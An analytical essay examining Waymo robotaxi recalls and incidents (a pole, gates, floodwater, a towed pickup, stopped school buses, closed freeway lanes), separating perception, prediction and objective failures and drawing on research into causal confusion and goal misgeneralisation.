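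Koopman is right on the more important point, that a car should not need a map to avoid a pole its sensors have already detected. No map will include a pole that went up yesterday. Adding the edge to the map is still worthwhile, because it protects the car if the score is wrong again. Either change alone would have prevented this crash, so we can't tell from Waymo making both which one it considered the real repair, or how much credit each deserves.

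It is also unclear what the software update changed. Wessling reports that it corrects the low damage score, but Waymo described it to NHTSA as an update "to improve the ADS response" to poles, which could equally mean a change to the planner.

Koopman also asks how such a score could have got through reviews, simulation and road testing. The truth table suggests that the low score could have been present for a long time without causing a collision. A test car that drives down the middle of an alley never has a pole in its path, and on most streets a mapped kerb keeps the car away from poles whatever their score. Engineers could have found the low score by checking the scores directly, for instance by listing every tall, fixed object that the software scored as harmless to hit.

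### Gates and chains

A year after the pole crash, Waymo recalled 1,212 cars because of collisions with chains, gates and similar barriers. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025), the company attributes the collisions to how the ADS detected a barrier or how it responded after detecting one, which covers nearly everything between the sensors and the brakes. NHTSA (2025) omits this distinction from its own summary, which refers only to "the software". Waymo gave no answer in the recall form's separate field for the cause of the defect, either in this report or in those on the pole, the flood and the towed pickup.

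The vague wording may be accurate, because the collisions probably had several causes. NHTSA had asked about seven collisions from between December 2022 and April 2024. Waymo reported nine more, the last on 11 December 2024. None of the collisions injured anyone. A chain across a driveway is thin and reflects few lidar pulses, so an ADS could miss it or dismiss it as noise. But a vehicle can hit a gate even when its ADS has detected it.

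One such collision happened in a Los Angeles car park in December 2024, according to Waymo's account in Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* (2025). A Waymo car stopped at a closed gate arm. The arm rose to let another vehicle through, and the Waymo car tried to go through too. The arm came down on the front of the car, which was moving at 4 mph. The ADS had detected the arm well enough to stop for it. It failed either to predict that the arm would close again or to apply a rule against using a gate opened for another vehicle, and better gate detection would not have corrected either error.

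NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE24016-1* (2024) asked for the evidence that could separate these explanations. It told Waymo to explain the decision-making behind each incident and to provide video synchronised with the car's planned path and its predictions for other road users. Where that did not fully explain the car's behaviour, Waymo had to add views of what the perception and planning software was doing. The incidents included the pole crash. NHTSA noted that several collisions involved "clearly visible objects", which makes a pure sensing failure less likely, at least for the cameras.

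In a follow-up letter, *Information Request ID PE24016-2* (2024), NHTSA asked for the causal factors and "failure mechanism(s)" behind each type of behaviour. It also classed gates and chains that control traffic as traffic control devices, alongside signs and signals. This classification is useful for thinking about the Los Angeles collision, because a driver who treats a gate as a signal will check whom it is letting through, while an ADS that treats it only as an obstacle has no reason to wait once the arm is up.

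Waymo could ask NHTSA to keep its answers confidential. The Star's *US closes probe into Waymo self-driving collisions, unexpected behavior* (2025) reports that NHTSA closed the investigation in July 2025 without further action, citing the pole and barrier recalls. NHTSA may well have learned what caused each collision, but the public explanation still leaves open whether the failures were in detection or response.

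The remedy adds little evidence about the cause. Waymo rolled out a software release to the whole fleet between 7 November and 26 December 2024, with no change to the map. It told NHTSA that the release had "significantly reduced the likelihood" of such collisions but gave no figures. The 11 December collision happened during the rollout, so the car could have been running either the old or the new software.

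### Floodwater in San Antonio

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car in San Antonio, Texas, came to a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph limit. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo states that the car "detected potentially untraversable flood water and proceeded at reduced speed". The car did not collide with another road user. The water swept it into a creek, according to Transport Topics' *Waymo Halts Robotaxi Service in 5 Cities Over Flood Risk*.

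This looks like an objective failure, since the ADS had registered the danger and still ranked driving on above stopping, but the diagnosis depends on the probability behind the word "potentially", which Waymo has not published. Suppose the penalty is 1,000 points for driving into deep water and 20 for stopping in a fast lane, where another car might run into the back. The car should then stop whenever the chance of deep water is above 2 per cent. If the ADS estimated the chance at 30 per cent and drove on, its priorities were wrong. If it estimated 1 per cent when the road was plainly impassable, its priorities may have been fine and its perception poor. It could even have been a sensing failure, because the surface of muddy water gives little indication of its depth.

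The car might also have detected the water too late. At 40 mph, with half a second's delay and a deceleration of 4 metres per second squared on a wet road, it would have needed about 49 metres to stop. Waymo's report gives no distance, but it describes the defect as a tendency to "slow but not stop", which sounds more like a decision to continue than a stop that came too late.

The Next Web attributes the incident to a decision system that "had no hard-stop condition for water in its path", but this is the outlet's own inference. Waymo described the defect as limited to higher-speed roads, and a spokesperson repeated this in the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo recalls thousands of its driverless cars* (2026). This suggests that the cars respond differently to floods on slower streets, perhaps by stopping. If so, the software could already stop for water, and the fault was in when it did so. Either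 a heavier penalty for stopping on fast roads or greater difficulty in judging water from further away would explain the difference.

Waymo's immediate response could not show why the car drove into the floodwater. On the day of the incident, Waymo used weather-related controls and map changes to restrict when and where its cars could drive, in effect reducing their operational design domain. It later recalled the software in 3,791 cars. Earlier restrictions would have kept the car away from the flood, but so would leaving it in a garage. Wright and Puppe raise this problem with the example of a speeding driver who might have been playing golf instead. The restrictions did not change how the car estimated the water or decided to continue, so they tested neither perception nor the objective.

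The restrictions also worked only if someone predicted the flood. On 20 May an empty Waymo car got stuck on a flooded road in Atlanta. Waymo told The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026) that the flooding had come before any flash flood advisory. By the next day Waymo had paused service in Atlanta, Austin, Dallas and Houston. Service in San Antonio had already stopped in late April. The Atlanta incident shows why a car needs to be able to stop for water by itself.

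A permanent repair could be more informative. In its letter of 11 May, *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), NHTSA marked the remedy as "not supplied" and required an amended report. Waymo said it was still developing a permanent repair. If the final version changes only the rule for stopping, and the cars then stop for floods they would previously have entered, that would be good evidence of an objective failure. If it also changes how the cars estimate depth, the two explanations will again be hard to separate without a replay.

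### The pickup towed backwards

Waymo's first recall, in February 2024, is the easiest of the four to place in the chain. On 11 December 2023, a tow truck in Phoenix was driving straight along a central turn lane, pulling a pickup truck backwards. The pickup was at an angle, partly in the next lane. A Waymo car coming up behind in that lane hit the pickup with its front left corner. The tow truck kept going, and several minutes later a second Waymo car hit the same pickup. Both collisions were at low relative speed and injured nobody.

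In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024), Waymo says the ADS may have "incorrectly predicted the future motion of the towed vehicle". The wheels on the pickup's rearmost axle were turned to one side, which held it at a constant angle and kept it from following directly behind the tow truck. Waymo does not say what the ADS predicted. The ADS might have expected the pickup to swing back into line, as a trailer normally does, or to travel in the direction it was pointing.

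This was a prediction failure. But if the ADS represented the two trucks as separate vehicles, without the link between them, the bad forecast resulted from an incomplete description of the scene.

In the second collision, another car with its own sensors hit the same pickup in much the same way, so a random sensor fault is a very unlikely explanation. The collision is weaker evidence about how often the problem would arise, because both cars hit the same badly towed vehicle. Waymo called the configuration "exceptionally rare".

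The software probably also failed to generalise, since Waymo's cars routinely follow ordinary vehicles without hitting them. Waymo updated the software in all 444 affected cars between 20 December 2023 and 12 January 2024. But on 13 May 2024, someone in Phoenix filmed a Waymo car repeatedly leaving its lane as it followed a towed tree. NHTSA then asked how the system handled normally stationary objects that it detects as moving. The tree may have caused an error in perception rather than in forecasting. Either way, updating the ADS to handle a pickup towed at an odd angle had not prepared it for every unusual towed object.

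## Waymo vehicles passing stopped school buses, 2025 and 2026

Waymo recalled its software in December 2025 because its cars slowed or stopped for school buses that were picking up or dropping off children, then drove on while the buses still had their red lights flashing or their stop arms out. A stop arm is a hinged stop sign that swings out from the driver's side of an American school bus. None of the incidents that led to the recall involved a collision. Texas law requires drivers to stop and remain stopped while a bus displays these signals.

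The violations were still dangerous. NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025) reports that in Austin, Texas, one car passed a bus while a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road. Waymo told NHTSA that its cars could detect and avoid pedestrians while passing a bus. That gives some protection, but a bus can hide a child until the last moment. A car travelling at 20 mph needs about 10 metres to stop, assuming a half-second delay before braking and a deceleration of 7 metres per second squared.

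### Getting out of the way

In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo explains that it had already designed its ADS to avoid holding up "priority vehicles", which include public buses and school buses. On 20 August 2025 it released software with a new method for predicting other road users' intentions, and most of the fleet received it in mid-September. With the new method, the ADS sometimes calculated that a car waiting for a school bus might be blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and drove the car on to get out of the way.

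In the first example known to Waymo, on 22 September, a car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and then continued past its stop arm. Engineers identified the behaviour in October while investigating a rise in such events. On 30 October, Waymo decided to send out a correction before its next regular release, and all 3,067 affected cars had it by 17 November. The company linked the behaviour to 12 traffic citations dated between 25 September and 14 November.

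Waymo does not say what its cars predicted. The ADS may have expected a bus to pull away while it was still loading children, which would be a prediction failure. The prediction could also have been right, because a bus at a stop will soon move on, and a car waiting across its path will then be in the way. Even so, the car must wait until the bus's signals are turned off.

### What changed last and what the car ranked wrongly

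If Waymo's explanation is correct, the violations required both the old priority and the new prediction method:

| | Old prediction method | New prediction method |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Getting out of the way ranks above waiting | The car waits | The car may drive past the bus |
| Waiting ranks above getting out of the way | The car waits | The car waits |

The old priority was harmless in these encounters until the prediction method changed. The harm required both the priority and the new method, so each passes the but-for test. Each also passes the NESS test, because the two were sufficient only together.

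The car had stopped for the bus's signals and then treated getting out of the way as more important. An engineer who asks what the car ranked wrongly will blame that priority, even though nobody had changed it. It is also sensible to check what changed last, since a problem that appears with a new release usually comes from something in that release. That approach leads to the prediction method and suggests restoring the old one.

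The priority is the better candidate for the underlying fault. Suppose the planner sets the penalty for blocking a bus at 8 points times the probability that the car is blocking it, and compares this with a 5-point penalty for passing a bus with its signals on. If the old method puts the probability at 0.1, the blocking penalty is 0.8 points and the car waits. If the new method puts it at 0.7, the blocking penalty is 5.6 points and the car drives on. Restoring the old method would stop the violation until some later change pushed the probability above 0.625. Raising the passing penalty to 100 points would stop it at every probability, because the blocking penalty can never exceed 8.

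The old ranking would be unsafe even with perfect predictions, because sometimes the car really is in the bus's way. The failure was therefore in the objective, and the prediction change exposed it. Consistent with this, Waymo says the updated ADS no longer ranks moving out of the way above staying still for a bus with its signals on. The company does not mention returning to the old prediction method.

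The prediction change matters more for explaining how the fault got past Waymo's testing. The engineers who changed the prediction method may have had no reason to examine a rule that had caused no trouble. Testing each new release on recorded school-bus stops could have revealed the problem even if nobody suspected the rule. Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, points out that if the violations were new, Waymo's earlier miles were a poor guide to safety around buses, because different software had driven them. Waymo's cars passed 100 million miles in July 2025, a month before the release.

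The case also doesn't fit neatly with ISO's idea of a triggering condition, because nothing outside the car had changed. Stopped school buses were as ordinary in October as in May, but the software update made them a triggering condition.

### Violations outside Waymo's explanation

FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles* reports that the city's school district recorded 19 violations between 19 August and 14 November 2025. Waymo linked 12 citations to the recalled behaviour, so its count leaves out at least seven of the Austin violations.

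Atlanta's public schools reported six cases between May and 11 November, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (2025). The August release cannot have caused a case in May. Waymo told NHTSA of "increased rates" of passing buses, which implies that its cars had sometimes passed them before. Koopman asked whether the behaviour was old or new, and the dates suggest it was a mix of the two.

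The lack of earlier reports from Austin is only weak evidence that violations were rare. The school district did not find them until it reviewed video from its buses after hearing about an incident in Atlanta. None of its bus drivers had reported a violation, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times*.

That Atlanta incident, on 22 September, may have had a different cause. According to NHTSA, a Waymo car approached the right side of a stopped school bus from a side street and stopped. It then drove round the front of the bus, close to students who were getting off, and down the left side past the stop arm. Waymo said the car did this because it could not see the flashing lights or the stop sign (*Feds ask Waymo about robotaxis repeatedly passing school buses in Austin*). If so, the incident began with a sensing failure, because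 the bus blocked the car's view of the signals.

The explanation is plausible for the start of the manoeuvre, since the stop arm was on the far side of the bus. It is less convincing for the rest, because the car drove across the front of the bus, and school buses also have red lights there. The car stopped and then moved off again, which would also fit the behaviour covered by the recall. The public account does not show which explanation is correct.

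### The repair as a test

If the wrong ranking caused the violations and the update corrected it, violations of that kind should have ended once every car had the update. According to FOX Business' *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars*, the district complained of five violations in November after Waymo said it had updated its software. These are a poor test because the cars involved may still have had the old software. The last violation in the district's list of 19 came on 14 November, three days before the rollout finished.

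A violation on 1 December is better evidence, and the district said in a statement that it showed the changes had not resolved the issue. By 23 January 2026, Waymo's cars had committed at least two dozen violations in Austin, at least four of them since the update (CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*).

The rate seems to have fallen from roughly 1.5 violations a week (19 in about 12 weeks) to about 0.6 or 0.7 a week (four or five in the seven or so weeks of term between the rollout and late January). The numbers are small and not adjusted for how much the cars drove, but they are consistent with Waymo's claim of "material improvement".

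One possible explanation for why the violations became rarer but did not stop is that Waymo's diagnosis was wrong, and something other than the ranking made the cars drive on. The improvement could then have come from what Waymo calls "other enhancements" to behaviour around school buses, which were also part of the November release. Because the release included these other changes, even a complete end to the violations would not have proved the diagnosis.

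The diagnosis could instead have been right but the repair incomplete. For example, the new ranking might apply only when the ADS is confident that the bus's signals are on. Or the repair could have worked fully while another fault kept causing the same outcome.

Engineers could use the cars' logs to tell these explanations apart. If an updated car's software had determined that it was blocking the bus just before it drove on, the repair was probably incomplete. Otherwise, there was another cause. Engineers could also test Waymo's diagnosis by replaying the 12 cited incidents with only the ranking changed. If the cars still drove on, Waymo had misidentified the cause. They could then restore the old ranking and change only the prediction method to check the other half of Waymo's explanation.

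Waymo says it validated the update before releasing it, but has not published the results. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), a letter of 3 December, requested much of the evidence that such an analysis needs, including each car's software version, planned path and predictions for other road users, Waymo's simulations, and video of any remote assistance.

### The wrong answer on 12 January 2026

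NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account, describes an incident on East Oltorf Street in Austin at about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January. A school bus had stopped to pick up students, with its red lights flashing and both stop arms out. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop for it.

Three other cars then passed the bus. The Waymo car sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" A fourth car went by before an agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo car then drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out. Another car followed, and nobody crashed.

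The recalled behaviour probably played no part. The Waymo car was travelling in the opposite direction, in its own lane, so its software was unlikely to have classified it as blocking the bus. The car moved because a person had told the system that the bus's signals were off. The corrected ranking could not help, because it keeps the car stopped only when the system treats the signals as on.

The agent's error appears to pass the but-for test, because the car would presumably have waited if the answer had been "Yes". The ADS's failure to recognise the signals for itself also appears to pass. A sensing failure is unlikely, because it was daylight, the weather was clear and the bus's lights were flashing. Waymo already had reason to check how well its cars recognised the signals. It had met the school district and worked with it to collect data on "various light patterns and conditions", according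 to FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses*.

Waymo also let the car proceed on one agent's answer. A wrong "No" sent it past children boarding a bus, while a wrong "Yes" would only have delayed an empty car until the bus moved off. Because the first error is so much worse, Waymo could have required a second agent to agree, or kept the car still until its cameras showed the stop arms folding in. Either rule would have caused some needless waiting. How much depends on how often the cars send agents this question about buses with their signals off, which Waymo has not published.

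The NTSB has not said what the agent could see or how long they had to look, though the agent is the easiest person to blame, as the operator was in Tempe. It is also unclear how common such errors are. Senator Markey's office questioned Waymo and other companies about their remote assistance and found that all of them refused to disclose how often their agents step in.

The NTSB is also investigating the other Austin incidents, including one on 14 January with a bus on a special-needs route. In January it expected the work to take 12 to 14 months.

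### NHTSA's inquiry into the repair

On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query, an inquiry into whether a recall has worked, covering 2,895 Waymo cars. Most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after Waymo finished the November 2025 update, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). NHTSA will assess whether the update was adequate and look for the causes of the later incidents.

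The Bot Mutiny blog post *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) gives the most detailed public description of the counts. In the opening document for query RQ26006, NHTSA lists eight traffic citations from the Austin school district and marks Waymo's count and the total as confidential. It is not clear why NHTSA lists only eight, when the district had documented 19 violations by mid-November 2025.

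We can infer little about whether the update helped from the fact that most of the violations came after it, because the total is undisclosed and the recalled software was in wide use for only about nine weeks before the update was complete. The period since then is much longer. If Waymo's cars had committed 20 violations in those nine weeks and 30 in the next 30 weeks of term, 60 per cent would have come after the update even though the weekly rate had more than halved. Waymo's cars did, however, continue to pass stopped school buses after the update.

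Waymo says it has made "significant improvements" and received no citations since March 2026. If violations continued through the winter and then stopped, something other than the November update probably stopped them. It could have been another software change or better instructions for remote agents, but Waymo did not say. Citations are an incomplete measure of violations, because a person or a camera on the bus has to record each one.

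The public evidence best supports a second cause, because the 12 January incident came about differently but had the same outcome, and the Atlanta reports began before the August release. Waymo's diagnosis still looks right for many of the autumn violations, since they increased after the release and became rarer after the repair. It is still unknown whether the repair completely removed the recalled behaviour. A similar question arose over closed freeway lanes. Waymo began one software repair for these in June 2026 and announced a further recall in November, according to NHTSA (2026) and The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*.

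### Are human drivers worse?

The Austin district asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m., when school buses were running. A pause would have prevented violations during those hours even if their cause was still uncertain. Waymo refused, saying it believed its recent fixes were sufficient (Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025)). Its chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, said the November updates had made its cars better than human drivers around stopped school buses (KSAT's *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping* (2025)).

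School Transportation News' *intersection of autonomous vehicles and school buses* counts about one violation for every four Waymo cars in the Austin area and one for every 263 ordinary vehicles, which makes Waymo's rate per vehicle about 65 times as high. Human drivers commit far more violations in total because they drive far more cars. Peña put the total in Austin at more than 10,000 a year before the district reduced it.

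That comparison is unfair to Waymo because a robotaxi may be on the road for much of the day, while most private cars are parked. If each Waymo car drove ten times as far as an ordinary car, the ratio would fall to about 6.5. Koopman's rough estimate is that Waymo's record was perhaps ten times worse than human drivers'. Most of the violations behind these figures came before the update, so they cannot refute Peña's claim about the updated cars. But if the update halved the rate, a ratio of 6.5 would still be about three.

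Waymo also says its cars have 12 times fewer crashes that injure pedestrians than human drivers do. This could be true even if the cars are worse than people at stopping for school buses, because none of these violations led to a crash.

A better measure would be the share of encounters with a stopped school bus, with its signals on, in which the driver or ADS passes it. NHTSA has asked Waymo how many times each of its cars has encountered a stopped school bus. The district could use its bus cameras to count the human drivers who stop as well as those who don't. Five human drivers passed the bus on East Oltorf Street on 12 January, but calculating a rate would also require the number who stopped.

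## Waymo vehicles in closed freeway lanes, 2026

Between April and November 2026, Waymo's cars drove into closed freeway lanes or construction zones at least 24 times. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries in the 11 autumn incidents, and its filing on the 13 spring incidents mentions none. The incidents were still dangerous because road crews work on foot in closed lanes and a car at freeway speed needs a long distance to stop.

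Waymo had little experience of freeway driving. It extended its service to freeways in San Francisco, Phoenix and Los Angeles only in 2025, according to CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*.

### Signs in Phoenix, cones in the Bay Area

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) contains Waymo's account of its cars entering freeway construction zones that spring. On 11 April, a car in Phoenix drove past ramp-closure signs into a construction zone, and on 19 April five more cars did the same. The road works were planned in advance. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its operation identified and responded to closures.

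On 18 May, seven cars entered freeway lanes under construction in the San Francisco Bay Area by driving between the cones that closed the adjacent lane. Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day. On 8 June it decided to recall the software in all 3,871 of its fifth-generation cars that could drive on freeways without a human driver.

Elliot Slade, a passenger in one of the May incidents, told CBS that the lanes were merging and other cars were "all over the place". He said his car sped up as it went through the construction zone, with police chasing it.

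### Two causes joined by "and/or"

Waymo attributes the defect to giving too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway "and/or failing to recognize the construction zone". The first would be a failure of the objective and the second most likely a failure of perception, since highway crews use cones and signs that are easy to see. The filing gives the "and/or" explanation for the Bay Area entries but lists only a failure to recognise the signs for the Phoenix cars. The uncertainty about whether priorities played a part therefore mainly concerns the seven cars in May.

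If a car's ADS has no representation of a construction zone, it cannot rank the zone too low. Both causes can therefore apply to the same car only if its ADS partly recognised the closure, for example by giving it a 30 per cent probability, and then gave that probability too little weight. Waymo may also have meant that some cars failed in one way and some in the other.

The cars' logs could show why they entered the closed lanes if they contain the ADS's list of objects, its estimate of whether each lane was open, and its scores for the manoeuvres it compared. If the cones are missing from the list, the detector failed. If the cones are listed but the lane behind them is marked as open, the ADS detected the cones but didn't recognise that they closed the lane, which is still a perception failure. If the lane is marked as closed and the planner still ranked entering it as the best option,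 perhaps to avoid a merging truck, the objective was at fault.

Where a learned system keeps no such records, engineers could run it through altered versions of the scene:

| Test scene | Car that does not recognise the closure | Car that recognises it but ranks other hazards higher |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cones and another hazard to avoid | Enters | Enters |
| Same cones, no other hazard | May still enter | Stays out |
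| Cones and hazard, with the lane marked as closed by hand | Stays out | Enters |

If a car had partly recognised the closure, its error would be harder to classify, because either better recognition or a heavier penalty for entering closed lanes might have kept it out.

Slade's account weakly supports the idea that the car failed to recognise the road works, since a car that had recognised them would normally slow down. But Waymo's repair, among other changes, made cars slow down in suspected construction zones, so the old software might have sped up even if it had recognised the zone.

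Waymo had said it would restrict freeway driving until it identified the root causes. The first version of the recall report, which NHTSA received on 17 June, gave only a general outline of the remedy. Waymo amended the report on 2 July, after updating every car, but kept the same description of the defect and again left the cause field blank. Waymo had either not separated the two causes or chosen not to publish the answer.

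### A repair that changed everything at once

The June software improved how the cars recognised construction zones and gave those zones more priority over other hazards. It made the cars slow down when they might be in a construction zone and respond better to emergency vehicles there. Waymo also changed its operations to keep cars away from planned road works and to let remote staff help more when a car entered one.

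Even if the entries had stopped completely, nobody could have told which change was responsible, a problem that also arose with the school-bus repair. The operational changes make the diagnosis especially difficult, because if Waymo's staff route cars around every planned closure, entries will become rarer even if the software is no better at recognising cones. The lower speed makes entries less dangerous without making them rarer.

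Waymo told NHTSA that it began returning to freeways on 25 June. On 29 July, *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* (Holt, 2026) reported the return.

### Eleven more entries and a ban

The cars entered closed lanes eight more times between 1 October and 6 November. On 6 November Waymo changed where its cars could drive, to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes", according to the recall notice that Wilkins (2026) quotes in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*. Three days later, three more cars drove into lanes closed off with cones.

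California's DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November, calling them an "imminent hazard". The Straits Times' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* reports that the DMV cited two incidents. Three cars entered a construction zone on 5 November, and the next day a car tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic. The ban will last until Waymo shows that it has corrected the problems. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* adds that the DMV will review evidence that the cars can detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles.

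Waymo then paused driverless freeway service across the United States, and on 19 November it filed a second recall, 26E086, covering 4,488 cars. Wilkins quotes a description of the new defect, "improperly recognizing and failing to avoid" closed lanes. He credits the phrase to the DMV, but his link leads to the recall report. If the words are Waymo's, the company no longer mentions other hazards, but "failing to avoid" could still include a planning failure, in which the car recognised the closure and drove in anyway.

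As of 30 November, Waymo was still working on a remedy, and its only safeguard was to keep the cars off freeways (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). The company told CBS it would continue testing on freeways with specialists behind the wheel.

The autumn entries show that the June repair was inadequate, but not which part of it failed. The failure rate can't be calculated from them because Waymo has not published how many closures its cars passed correctly. The second recall includes Waymo's sixth-generation system, which has different sensors. If both generations entered closed lanes, the fault is probably in software or training data that they share.

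If the three cars of 5 November are among the eight in the recall, 18 of the 24 entries happened on four days. This suggests that a few particular layouts led one car after another into closed lanes, so the 24 entries may represent far fewer than 24 distinct problems. If Waymo had closed each stretch to the rest of its fleet after the first car's entry, even before it knew the cause, many of the later cars might never have reached the cones.

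### Cones, speed and maps

These look like generalisation failures. Waymo's cars had driven many millions of miles on city streets before most of them carried passengers on freeways, and freeway road works differ from city ones in ways that matter to an ADS.

One difference is that cones can stand further apart on freeways than on city streets. The US Federal Highway Administration's *Manual on Uniform Traffic Control Devices* (2023) advises that the gap between cones beside a closed lane, in feet, should be no more than twice the speed limit in miles per hour. That allows gaps of 50 feet (15 metres) on a 25 mph street and 130 feet (40 metres) on a 65 mph freeway, although states can require closer spacing. Human drivers treat a row of cones as a barrier even when the gaps are this wide. An ADS that had learned from city streets how wide an opening must be could treat the gaps along a closed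 freeway lane as openings.

At freeway speeds, a car also has to recognise a closure from much further away. With half a second's delay and a deceleration of 7 metres per second squared, it needs about 15 metres to stop from 25 mph and about 75 metres from 65 mph. Cones that are further away take up fewer pixels and return fewer lidar points.

A car on a freeway also has less time to get help from remote staff. Andrew Hawkins, transportation editor of The Verge, raises this problem in KJZZ's *Waymo pulled its driverless cars from all U.S. freeways. Here's why* (2026). In San Francisco, Cruise's remote staff took roughly five seconds just to connect to the car, and a car at 70 mph travels more than 150 metres in five seconds. The Waymo car that sent a query about a school bus in Austin could stay stopped until it got an answer, but stopping in a freeway lane is dangerous.

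Temporary works also contradict the map, and a map that is nearly always right can make an ADS too slow to act on a sign. Suppose one ramp in 10,000 is closed at any moment, and the detector finds 95 per cent of closure signs but mistakenly reports a sign at one open ramp in 1,000. Out of 10 million ramps, it correctly reports 950 closures and wrongly reports about 10,000, so only about 9 per cent of its closure reports are right. A planner that avoids a ramp only when it is probably closed would drive past almost every genuine sign.

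Waymo could give the car a schedule of planned works. If half the ramps on the schedule are closed at a given time, a report that one of them is closed is right 99.9 per cent of the time. A schedule would have helped in Phoenix, where the works were planned, but it would not help with a lane that a crew closes an hour after a crash. Alternatively, Waymo could have the planner avoid the ramp even when the chance that it is closed is only 9 per cent, because a detour adds a few minutes and a wrong entry could kill someone.

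### Learning from the wrong cue

In the simplest kind of generalisation failure, the system cannot recognise the new situation. In another kind, it recognises the situation but still does the wrong thing, because it learned to follow something that usually accompanied the right behaviour.

*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes one way this happens. Imitation learning trains a network to copy recorded human behaviour. Suppose the recordings show a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. The light predicts braking almost perfectly, so the network learns to brake when the light is on, and pedestrians have little effect on its braking. When the network drives by itself, the light stays off until the network brakes, so the network lacks its cue and does not brake. A network trained with the dashboard covered would copy the recordings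 slightly less accurately but drive much better.

The three researchers tested the idea in simple control tasks and Atari games by adding the previous action to what the networks could observe. The extra information made the networks perform worse. More recordings of the same kind don't solve the problem, since the misleading cue fits them as well as the true cause does. With n possible cues, there are 2ⁿ combinations the network might rely on. The researchers trained one network that could work with any combination, then found the right combination by letting the network act or by asking an expert what to do in selected situations.

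*Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving* (Codevilla, Santana and colleagues, 2019) reports a similar fault in simulated driving. In recordings of driving, a stopped car usually stays stopped for the next moment because it is at a red light or in a queue. Networks trained on these recordings learned to treat low speed itself as a reason not to accelerate, and some of the simulated cars stopped and never set off again.

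Waymo researchers Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale described this risk in *ChauffeurNet* (2018). They noted that a network could copy human driving by simply continuing the car's past motion, so they hid that motion in half of the training examples. They also found that copying people was not enough even with 30 million examples, so they added artificial ones in which the car drifted off course or hit something.

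On a freeway, the misleading cue might be an empty lane. People often move into empty lanes, and in recordings those lanes are nearly always open, so a network could learn that an empty lane is good to enter. In road works, the lane is empty because it is closed. Recordings of careful drivers would contain few examples to correct this error, since they do not enter closed lanes.

### Pursuing the wrong goal

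In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) distinguish two ways a trained system can fail in a new setting. The system can lose its skill, or it can keep its skill and use it to pursue the wrong goal. They call the second failure *goal misgeneralisation*.

Their best-known experiment uses CoinRun, a video game in which an agent runs and jumps past obstacles. During training, the agent was rewarded for reaching a coin, which was always at the far right of the level. When the researchers then moved the coin, the agent still jumped over the obstacles skilfully, but it often ran past the coin to the end of the level. Reaching the coin and going right had earned the same reward throughout training, so the agent had not learned to distinguish them. Moving the coin in a small percentage of the training levels made the failure much rarer.

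Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, stress that this can happen even when the reward is exactly what the designers wanted. In one example, an agent had to visit coloured spheres in the right order and trained alongside a partner that knew the order. It learned to follow the partner. When the researchers swapped in a partner that took the wrong order, the agent still followed it and repeatedly lost points.

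The driving equivalent would be an ADS that had learned to keep away from other vehicles as a stand-in for driving safely. On most roads the two coincide, but beside a closed lane, the space furthest from other vehicles is where people may be working. This explanation fits Waymo's phrase about avoiding other freeway hazards quite well. The seven cars in May give it only weak support. They passed between the cones without a reported collision, which suggests that they could detect the cones as objects to steer around, but a car could easily pass through a 40-metre gap without detecting any cones.

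There is no public evidence that a network learned the priority. If Waymo's engineers set it by hand, this was an ordinary case of incomplete specification, and they could correct it by changing a weight. If a network learned it, the engineers would probably need to train it on examples in which the emptiest lane is the wrong one, just as the CoinRun agent needed levels with the coin in other places.

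Koopman suspects that Waymo's cars have trouble with subtle details, such as a gap between two cones, because the company moved to end-to-end AI that learns from examples (Clubic's *Mais pourquoi les robotaxis de Waymo galèrent-ils autant sur l'autoroute ?*, citing The Verge). He thinks a familiar object in an unfamiliar setting confuses such a system. This is plausible, but Waymo has no long public record of freeway driving with its older software, so it is hard to separate the effects of the new software from those of driving on freeways.

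### Tests on rare scenes

Researchers have built collections of unusual scenes to test for such failures before they happen on the road. Some, such as *CODA* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2022), test only recognition. *CODA* contains 1,500 real scenes with unusual objects. Standard detectors trained on large driving datasets scored no more than 12.8 per cent on a measure of how many of these objects they found and how accurately they located them. Newer detectors should do better, but the result shows that a detector's score on ordinary scenes can be a poor guide to how well it detects rare objects.

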